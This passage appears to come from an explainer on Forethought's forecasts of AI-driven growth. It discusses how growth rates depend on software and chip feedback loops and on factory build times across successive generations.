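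If neither software nor chip technology is enough, Forethought expects growth to start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and to become extremely fast only later. If each factory takes two years to build, a decade allows only five successive generations of factories, although each can be much larger than the last. But if the software loop succeeded, far more capable AI workers could design factories that take less time to build.
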